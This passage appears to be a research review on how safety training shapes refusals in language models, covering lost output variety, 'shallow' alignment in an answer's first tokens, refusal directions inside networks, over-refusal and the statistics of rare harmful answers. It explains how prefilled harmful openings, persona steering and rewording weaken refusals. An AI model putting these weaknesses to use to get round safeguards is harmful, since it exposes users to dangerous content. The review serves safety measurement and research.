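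Narrower output makes a model's refusals more consistent, but it also makes any harmful answer the model has settled on more consistent. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the early literature, adds that pretrained models often give well-calibrated probabilities, so events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. RLHF models may lose this calibration because the training skews their probabilities towards likely answers.

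Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the reward does not come from human preferences. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. At first, the models in training solved new questions faster than the untrained models did through repeated sampling. Their progress then slowed, and they ended up solving fewer questions with the same number of samples. The loss of variety also spread to questions the models had not yet solved, where they tried fewer distinct answers than the untrained models even though no reward had favoured any particular answer.

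The loss of variety also depends on how developers set up the training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for curiosity, which encourages the model to vary its choice of tokens in similar situations. The resulting models varied their wording and content more than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and their answers were of comparable quality. An earlier remedy, replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, had increased variety but reduced quality.

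### Separating examples from preferences

Researchers have disagreed about which stage of training reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed the loss to DPO in storytelling, to the reward-based stage in other creative tasks, and to training on examples in reasoning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* suggests one reason for the disagreement. It measured variety in individual token choices separately from variety in whole answers, and found that two training stages affected these measures differently.

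Karouzos and colleagues tried to settle the question with Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models with versions released after each stage of training. Two lines trained first on examples, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning from about 2.3 million examples generated by just two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages.

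The team drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction, using the same sampling settings for every model. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the team measured variety as the average distance between these lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Line | Examples | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
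|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Training on examples caused most of the loss of variety in both lines, so blaming RLHF for the whole difference between a pretrained model and a chatbot would have been a serious error here. The figure for DPO in the Think line is small partly because DPO came after the examples, which had left little variety to remove. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in Think but 37% in Instruct, so preference training had a large effect of its own when there was enough variety left to remove.

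Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and did not train new ones with one ingredient changed, so they report that the loss of variety varies with the data but do not show that the data caused it. The Instruct line, for example, began from the Think model after its examples stage, and its own examples restored some of the lost variety. The two lines also used different DPO data. RL-Zero doesn't show that RLHF on a pretrained model would preserve variety either, because its rewards came from checks on the answers and not from preferences.

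Differences in length and wording can distort measurements of variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares four stages of the older Olmo 2, cuts all answers to a prompt to the same length before scoring them, because text becomes easier to predict as an answer goes on. Otherwise, a change in length could be mistaken for a change in variety. On a fiction task, the Think model's vocabulary became far more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning. The 16 samples from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and those from the finished model to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished model's stories more than 97% of the time.

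Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which a developer would want to remove. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from eliminating wrong programs. Questions about contested values were among the worst affected. On one set of these questions, the Think line lost 78% of its variety, though some of its answers still contradicted one another.

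Turning off the Think models' written reasoning made their answers less accurate on many tasks but did not bring the variety back, which suggests that the narrowing lies in the trained parameters and not in the format of the answer.

None of these experiments separates the two stages as well for refusals. The Anthropic assistant shows that comparisons can produce refusals without human-written example answers, but its starting model had already learned from a prompt designed to make it harmless. InstructGPT had an example-trained version to compare with, but OpenAI was not training it to refuse. A clean test would make four versions of one pretrained model, trained on examples, preferences, both or neither, and give them all the same harmful requests and the same harmless requests that look harmful. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that no study had systematically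 compared training methods on diversity, generalisation and safety together.

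## Where in an answer and in a network refusals are learned

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, but not how much of its behaviour changed to produce those refusals. Researchers have looked for where the change occurs, both in an answer's sequence of tokens and in the activity inside the network. If training changes only how answers begin, it gives little protection when an answer begins differently.

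### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another language model. They ran each pair through a chat model and the pretrained model it was built from, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. In both the Llama and the Gemma models they tested, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

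Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later. At the start, the trained model therefore typically makes the tokens it chooses about six times as probable as the pretrained model does, compared with about 1.6 times later.

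A low divergence doesn't prove that safety training had no effect at a position, because text becomes easier to predict as an answer goes on, which leaves two models less room to differ. The measure also reflects style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the pretrained model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

Qi and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by having the chat models continue a harmful answer that was already under way. The share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as the existing part grew longer, though many results were still harmless.

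Opening words can also lead a model without safety training to refuse. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the answers of the pretrained models, which had received no safety training, with similar phrases. The harmful share of Llama's answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

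Suppose a library wants its chatbot to keep the endings of detective novels secret. Before training, 5% of the chatbot's answers begin with "Sorry" and decline. The rest begin with "The", and 97% of those name the murderer. Training raises the share that begin with "Sorry" to 99.9% and changes nothing else. The chatbot now gives away the ending in about 0.1% of its answers, down from 92%. But when an answer begins with "The", the chance of a spoiler is still 97%. A second chatbot, trained to stop itself after "The" as well as to begin with "Sorry", might name the murderer in only 5% of the answers that begin with "The". A test of a thousand questions would probably find about one spoiler from the first chatbot and none from the second, so ordinary testing barely distinguishes them.

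Sampling occasionally produces an unusual first token, and a shallowly aligned model can then fail because it has to continue from a position that its training hardly covered. People can also exploit this weakness deliberately.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of preference training from that of example answers, and they don't show that a model has lost the ability to refuse later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through an answer, the model's internal activity clearly separates harmful from harmless text. The two are much harder to tell apart from the activity at the last ordinary token of the answer. The model still has the information it would need to refuse, but doesn't normally act on it at that point.

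### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest a cause for each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example answers don't write half of a harmful reply and then a refusal. RLHF scores the model's own answers, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely receives a penalty for continuing a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. The paper gives each finished answer a harm score from 0 to 1 and writes h_t for the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Training minimises average harm, multiplied by a constant λ, plus a KL penalty. Young proves that position t contributes the following to the gradient of average harm, averaged over everything the model might have written before that position:

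Cov( h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the text before it. The second quantity in the covariance is the score function, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely. The score function averages to zero over the possible tokens, so harm that earlier tokens have already determined contributes nothing. Later changes in expected harm also average out, so only the change in expected harm due to the token at position t contributes.

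A four-token answer shows how this works. A model opens with "Sorry" or "Sure", each half the time. "Sorry" always leads to a harmless answer. After "Sure", the model writes "here" 80% of the time, which leads to harm, and "but" 20% of the time, which leads to a harmless warning. The last two tokens affect only the wording. If each choice has its own adjustable score, the covariance at each position is

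chance of reaching the choice × p(1 − p) × difference in expected harm

where p is the probability of the riskier token. At the first position this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20. At the second it is 0.5 × 0.16 × 1, or 0.08.

| Position | Choice | Expected harm | Signal at the start | Signal once "Sure" is at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" or "Sorry" | 0.8 or 0 | 0.200 | 0.0079 |
| 2, after "Sure" | "here" or "but" | 1 or 0 | 0.080 | 0.0016 |
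| 3 | Wording | No difference | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wording | No difference | 0 | 0 |

Young calls the point after which no token can change the outcome the harm horizon. Here it falls after the second token, so positions 3 and 4 receive no signal. The last column shows the signal when training has reduced the probability of opening with "Sure" to 1% and changed nothing else. The second token can still change the outcome, and an answer that begins with "Sure" is still harmful 80% of the time. But the signal at position 2 is 50 times weaker than at the start of training, because the model now rarely begins with "Sure". This is Qi and colleagues' explanation, expressed in Young's formula.

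Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, blame predictability instead. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. After "I cannot fulfil", the pretrained model can already finish the refusal, so training on the remaining words teaches it little. This is because a small change to a token's score changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099 when p is 99%, so the same change in score moves the probability about 25 times less.

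Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It assumes that, after some position, the pretrained model gives almost all the probability to the next token of the training answer. If the training steps are also few and small enough, the probabilities at later positions stay close to the pretrained model's. They assume, but don't prove, that the first tokens will change enough to produce a refusal.

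Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports only a softer version of the assumption. This weakens the theorem considerably, because at a probability of 0.5 the bound meant to show that later gradients are small rules out nothing. However, an average of 0.5 may combine some nearly certain tokens with some very uncertain ones, so the mechanism could still operate on part of a refusal.

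The explanations are compatible because they focus on different parts of the formula for the four-token example. Qi and colleagues focus on the chance of reaching a choice, Lyu and colleagues on p(1 − p), and Young on the difference in expected harm. However, the explanations apply to different kinds of training. Young's derivation assumes that the model generates the answers it learns from, as in PPO. DPO can train on a complete harmful answer that the model would almost never write, so it acts directly on the later tokens of that answer.

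Bach and colleagues propose another cause, which is that gradients weaken with distance from the start of an answer because later tokens depend on more context and influence fewer predictions. This applies to any fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why safety in particular should be shallow.

### Can standard training go deeper?

Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This goes further than the theorem, because the signal is exactly zero only if no possible continuation would change the harm score. A softmax model gives every continuation some probability, so an answer that has only begun with "Sure, here" isn't past the harm horizon. The model could still stop, warn the user or write something harmless. Young also proves that the signal is weak wherever a token resolves little of the uncertainty about harm, and only this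 weaker result applies to the later tokens of most answers.

The exact solution to the objective gives a direct test. When λ is 5, this solution multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by e⁻⁵, about 0.0067, and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Answer opens with "Sure" | 50% | 17% |
| Answer is harmful, given "Sure" | 80% | 2.6% |
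| Answer is harmful overall | 40% | 0.45% |

Most of the improvement comes from what the model does after "Sure", so the optimum of a standard objective can be deep. Training may still fail to reach it, because the training signal at later positions fades as the model learns to avoid the openings that lead to them. This would be a failure of optimisation, which Young explicitly rules out as the explanation.

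Young's argument holds once the rest of an answer can't change its harm score. If a judge gives an answer the maximum harm score as soon as it contains one dangerous instruction, stopping before the next instruction brings no extra reward, so the optimal model continues as the base model would. A judge that scored the amount of harm would reward stopping. The limit therefore depends partly on how the developer measures harm.

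A real network also uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening changes later behaviour. Young accepts this but argues that the later changes have nothing to do with harm. The proof assumes that harm is already determined, so any later change would count as unrelated to harm, even a sudden apology and a refusal to continue. Young's paper is theoretical, but Young proposes a better test, measuring how often trained and pretrained models switch to refusing from the same point in a harmful answer.

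The decision whether to refuse can also come later in an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The model's divergence from its untrained version grows during the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. This fits Young's account, in which training pressure concentrates wherever the outcome is decided, which need not be in the first few words.

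### Directions inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers average these lists separately over harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the position of a new request along it serves as a refusal score. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in chat models.

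A direction may correlate with refusal without causing it, so researchers also change the activity along the direction and observe the effect. When Maskey and colleagues repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the activity cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still refused no ordinary harmless requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals, but the remaining refusals suggest that it isn't the only cause.

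Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five independent directions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Strengthening any one of them, or any positive combination, makes refusals more likely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, yet shifting a model's activations along any of them produced a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding of a single direction, because several directions can feed into a shared mechanism, and a method that averages over many requests will find what those directions have in common.

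Mistaken refusals look different from correct ones inside the network. Maskey and colleagues compared the direction for refusing harmful requests with the average direction for refusing harmless ones and found a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The direction for refusing harmless requests also varied with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Suppressing the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so a developer can't fix over-refusal just by suppressing that direction.

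The effect of a refusal direction may also depend on other activity in the model. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, shifted two models towards a compliant persona. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent. Removing the persona direction at the layer where they had added it restored refusals to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the persona direction two layers later is a fairer test, because removing it at the same layer simply undoes the change, and this restored refusals to 85.9%. The result suggests that a model can compute a refusal signal that later processing prevents from reaching the answer.

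### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn.

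The activity at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled those it refused, and harmless requests it mistakenly refused resembled other harmless ones. The activity at the end of the input grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

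Moving harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, refusals reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To separate the two directions' causal effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

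This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal, and the direction may only make such words more likely. The harmful and harmless requests also came mostly from different datasets, which can differ in style as well as in harmfulness. But the mistakenly refused requests contained alarming language and still grouped with the harmless requests, so the harmfulness direction does more than detect dangerous words.

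The separation matters for diagnosing failures. If a model's activity marks a request as harmful and the model answers anyway, the problem lies in the link between recognising harm and refusing, and more examples of what counts as harmful may not help. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests barely changed the models' internal signal of harmfulness. They did not track how the signals develop during training, so their results don't show whether pretraining, example answers or preference training created them.

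### Models that reason before answering

Most of these studies used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because outside researchers need access to a model's internals. Larger commercial models may be organised differently. It is especially uncertain whether the findings apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because these models produce many more tokens during which the decision to refuse or comply could change.

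In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused request as more likely to be refused 84–95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance.

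Ri and colleagues also cut each reasoning text short and generated eight final answers from the part that remained. After 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers already agreed in most cases. About 74% of the apparent changes of decision between sentences came after the outcome was practically fixed. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it reduced either harmful answers or mistaken refusals in each model, but not both.

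Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a larger role for reasoning. They generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each text. In all four models tested, answers to the same request agreed much more when they also shared a reasoning text. On selected requests where the reasoning mattered most, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided whether an 8-billion-parameter model refused, and two openings that meant nearly the same thing could lead to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision formed more gradually. Intervening on a refusal direction worked less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models and damaged general reasoning.

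The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. Ri and colleagues' classifier compares different requests, many of which have a clear outcome from the start, while Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests that the same model could either refuse or comply with. Both found that early reasoning can determine the outcome, much as the first words of an answer do in an ordinary chat model.

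The decision to refuse can also fail at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety results, the internal refusal score dropped suddenly over the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better results showed little or no drop.

These results are harder to interpret as evidence about preference training, because three of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, without reinforcement learning of their own. The developer of the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had trained it to reason about written safety rules and then used reinforcement learning with a judge that had access to those rules. That training may explain the model's more gradual decisions, but the four models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

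## Measured rates of harmful answers

A model's internal activity can mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it. Researchers have to count answers to find out how often this happens. This is difficult because training leaves harmful answers with a small but nonzero probability, and a test that draws one answer per prompt will usually miss them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

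If a prompt has a query risk of p, the chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Query risk | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

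Whenever n × p equals 1, 63% of runs contain at least one harmful answer. The expected number per run is exactly one, but some runs contain two or more and 37% contain none.

The same formula shows how much a test with no failures proves. A model with query risk p gives n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when n tests show no failure. After 300 safe answers, the failure rate could still be 1%. To support a limit of one in a million, a developer needs about three million safe answers in a row.

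If all n answers came from one prompt, the limit applies to the query risk of that prompt. If the tester instead took one answer from each of n randomly chosen prompts, the limit applies only to the average query risk over the source of the prompts. The earlier chatbot that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts.

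### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests were worded plainly, with no attempt to defeat the models' safeguards. For each request, the team took one greedy answer and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

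| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests to which Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. With few samples per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples it did so for more.

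The last column counts a request with one harmful answer the same as a request with thousands, so it is a poor measure of how often a user would see a harmful answer. The rates for individual requests are also imprecise at this sample size. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a query risk of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For a single harmful answer, the interval is about 0.0003% to 0.056%. By the 3/n rule, each request for which Olmo 3 gave no harmful answers could still have a query risk of up to 0.03%.

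### How errors by the judge add up

Nobody can read 15 million answers, so these results depend on the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one flagged answer per request. One false alarm per 7,400 safe answers would be enough to produce the entire 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. That error rate would add only 0.014 percentage points to an average failure rate, so it matters mainly when a single flagged answer makes the whole request count as a failure.

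The Olmo 3 result limits how large this problem can be. The judge flagged no answers for 82% of the requests. If its false alarms were spread evenly over requests, they affected at most about two in every 100,000 of Olmo's answers. At that rate, false alarms would affect no more than 18% of the requests put to Llama, far short of 74%. This assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both models. It may not be, since a short refusal is easier to classify than a long answer that discusses the topic with warnings.

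The judge can also miss harmful answers. If it misses half of them, a request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has only a 39% chance of producing at least one flagged answer in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues list the judge among the limitations of their method. People could check for false alarms directly by reading a random selection of each model's flagged answers.

### Estimating a rate from fewer samples

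Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation and still can't measure a query risk of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

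Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original model gives it one time in 10,000 while the altered model gives it one time in ten. Each appearance in the altered model's output therefore counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. In 500 draws from the altered model, the answer appears about 50 times, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. In 500 draws from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 95%.

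The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, in tests with 20 leading questions for each. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't apply it to most commercial models.

The smallest estimates are less trustworthy. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers, so it didn't test the method where failures were rarest. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated query risk was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm. An estimate can also be far too low if the altered model favours one kind of harmful answer and the original model's failures are mostly of another kind. The formula is correct on average, but the more common kind may not appear in any one run.

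### The effect of wording

Query risk applies to an exact prompt and can change greatly with rewording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning and weren't designed to defeat safeguards, yet they often changed the estimated query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase.

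To confirm this with ordinary samples, the team drew 100 answers per prompt for a subset of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest paraphrases. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. These paraphrases are the riskiest of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the rate much less. But a service with many users receives many wordings of the same request, and its failures will come disproportionately from the riskiest ones.

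A jump from one in a million to 19% reflects a real difference in probability, not bad luck in sampling. It suggests that safety training covered the wording with the higher rate less well, or that the reward was less accurate for it.

### How much of the failure is due to sampling?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model changes how much it complies with a request when only the sampling changes. The study put 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, those answers did not all get the same label.

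The next table holds the temperature fixed and shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed among the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should always produce the same answer, but Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to only 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Larsen says this is probably because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The judge added to the variation by giving different labels to identical answers. This happened on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B's five answers were identical, but on only 1 of 643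 for Llama.

Most of these changes are between refusal and partial help, which is less alarming than a switch between refusal and full compliance. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, so that only full compliance counted as a failure, the average share of prompts with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. Fewer than 16 of 20 answers agreed for 89% of these requests, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

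Larsen also found that full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where it occurred in 3.0% of answers. If random sampling caused most harmful answers, greedy decoding should have produced fewer. Larsen cautions that answers at high temperature may be too incoherent to count as compliance, but the result still does not support the idea that lowering the temperature makes a model safer on average.

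This is compatible with the results of Angell and colleagues, where about 98% of the requests on which Llama 3.1 8B ever failed had a safe greedy answer, because the two results are about different questions. Suppose, as a made-up example with similar proportions, that 5 requests have a query risk of 60% and a harmful greedy answer, 227 have a query risk of 0.05% and a safe greedy answer, and a tester asks each request 10,000 times.

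| Requests | Harmful answers with sampling | Harmful answers with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with a query risk of 60% | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 227 with a query risk of 0.05% | 1,135 | 0 |

Sampling alone causes 227 requests to fail, which is nearly all of the requests that can fail. But those requests produce less than 4% of the harmful answers, and switching to greedy decoding would raise the total number of harmful answers from 31,135 to 50,000.

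Larsen's data suggest that real models have a group like the five. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers was fully compliant. Among these 454, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was only two. Twenty answers are too few to reveal a query risk of one in 10,000, so Larsen's data show mainly the high-risk group, while the data from the study with 10,000 samples also show the low-risk one.

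For a person who asks once, most of the danger probably comes from requests that are likely to get a harmful answer. The underlying cause is either that training didn't cover the request or that the reward favoured the wrong answer, rather than sampling. Counting answers can't show which of the two training failures occurred. Small probabilities also matter if someone is willing to ask thousands of times.

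Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for a reliable evaluation, because for Llama 3.1 8B the majority label among three samples matches the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time. Three is a sensible minimum for measuring a model's usual behavior, but not for detecting rare failures. When a prompt has a query risk of 1%, three samples contain no harmful answer 97% of the time, and the majority label counts a prompt with one harmful answer in 20 as a refusal.

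### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer can test thousands of prompts before release, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to produce a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues estimate the query risk of every prompt in the small set and use only the ten riskiest. The risk level that the riskiest 1% of prompts exceed indicates how bad the worst of 100 prompts will be, and the level for the riskiest 0.1% does the same for 1,000. They found that the negative logarithm of this level tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten points on suitably transformed axes and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

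Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a query risk of 0.034% and the worst of 1,000 has a query risk of 1.8%. The negative natural logarithms of these risks are about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves the value. The forecast values are therefore 2 for 10,000 prompts and 1 for 100,000, which correspond to query risks of 14% and 37%.

The main test used 100,000 computer-generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. To save computation, the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of small and large prompt sets, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

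The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release when it isn't. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

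In a smaller test, closer to what a developer would want to know, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated harmful information, so that an answer could count however it was worded. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's query risk would exceed 50%.

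Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer. This is the formula for repeated attempts with a different p for every prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each prompt has a low risk. For 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

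All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The large sets were at most about a thousand times bigger than the small ones, and a popular service would need to forecast well beyond that range. Some of its users would also change their prompts after a refusal, which the method doesn't model. Angell and colleagues report similar success in predicting the worst of one group of paraphrases from another group. Their random split probably put versions of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting a new kind of request.

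### Rates in developers' reports

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release. The rates in these cards are for much larger and newer models than the open ones above, but the developer chooses the prompts and the judge.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that 97.27% of Claude Opus 4's answers to single harmful requests were harmless, as were 98.76% of Opus 4.1's, so 2.73% and 1.24% were judged harmful. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's card, gives 99.78% harmless answers for Opus 4.5, or 0.22% harmful. As harmful answers became rarer, mistaken refusals of harmless requests about potentially sensitive topics increased from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, and were more frequent still when Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before answering.

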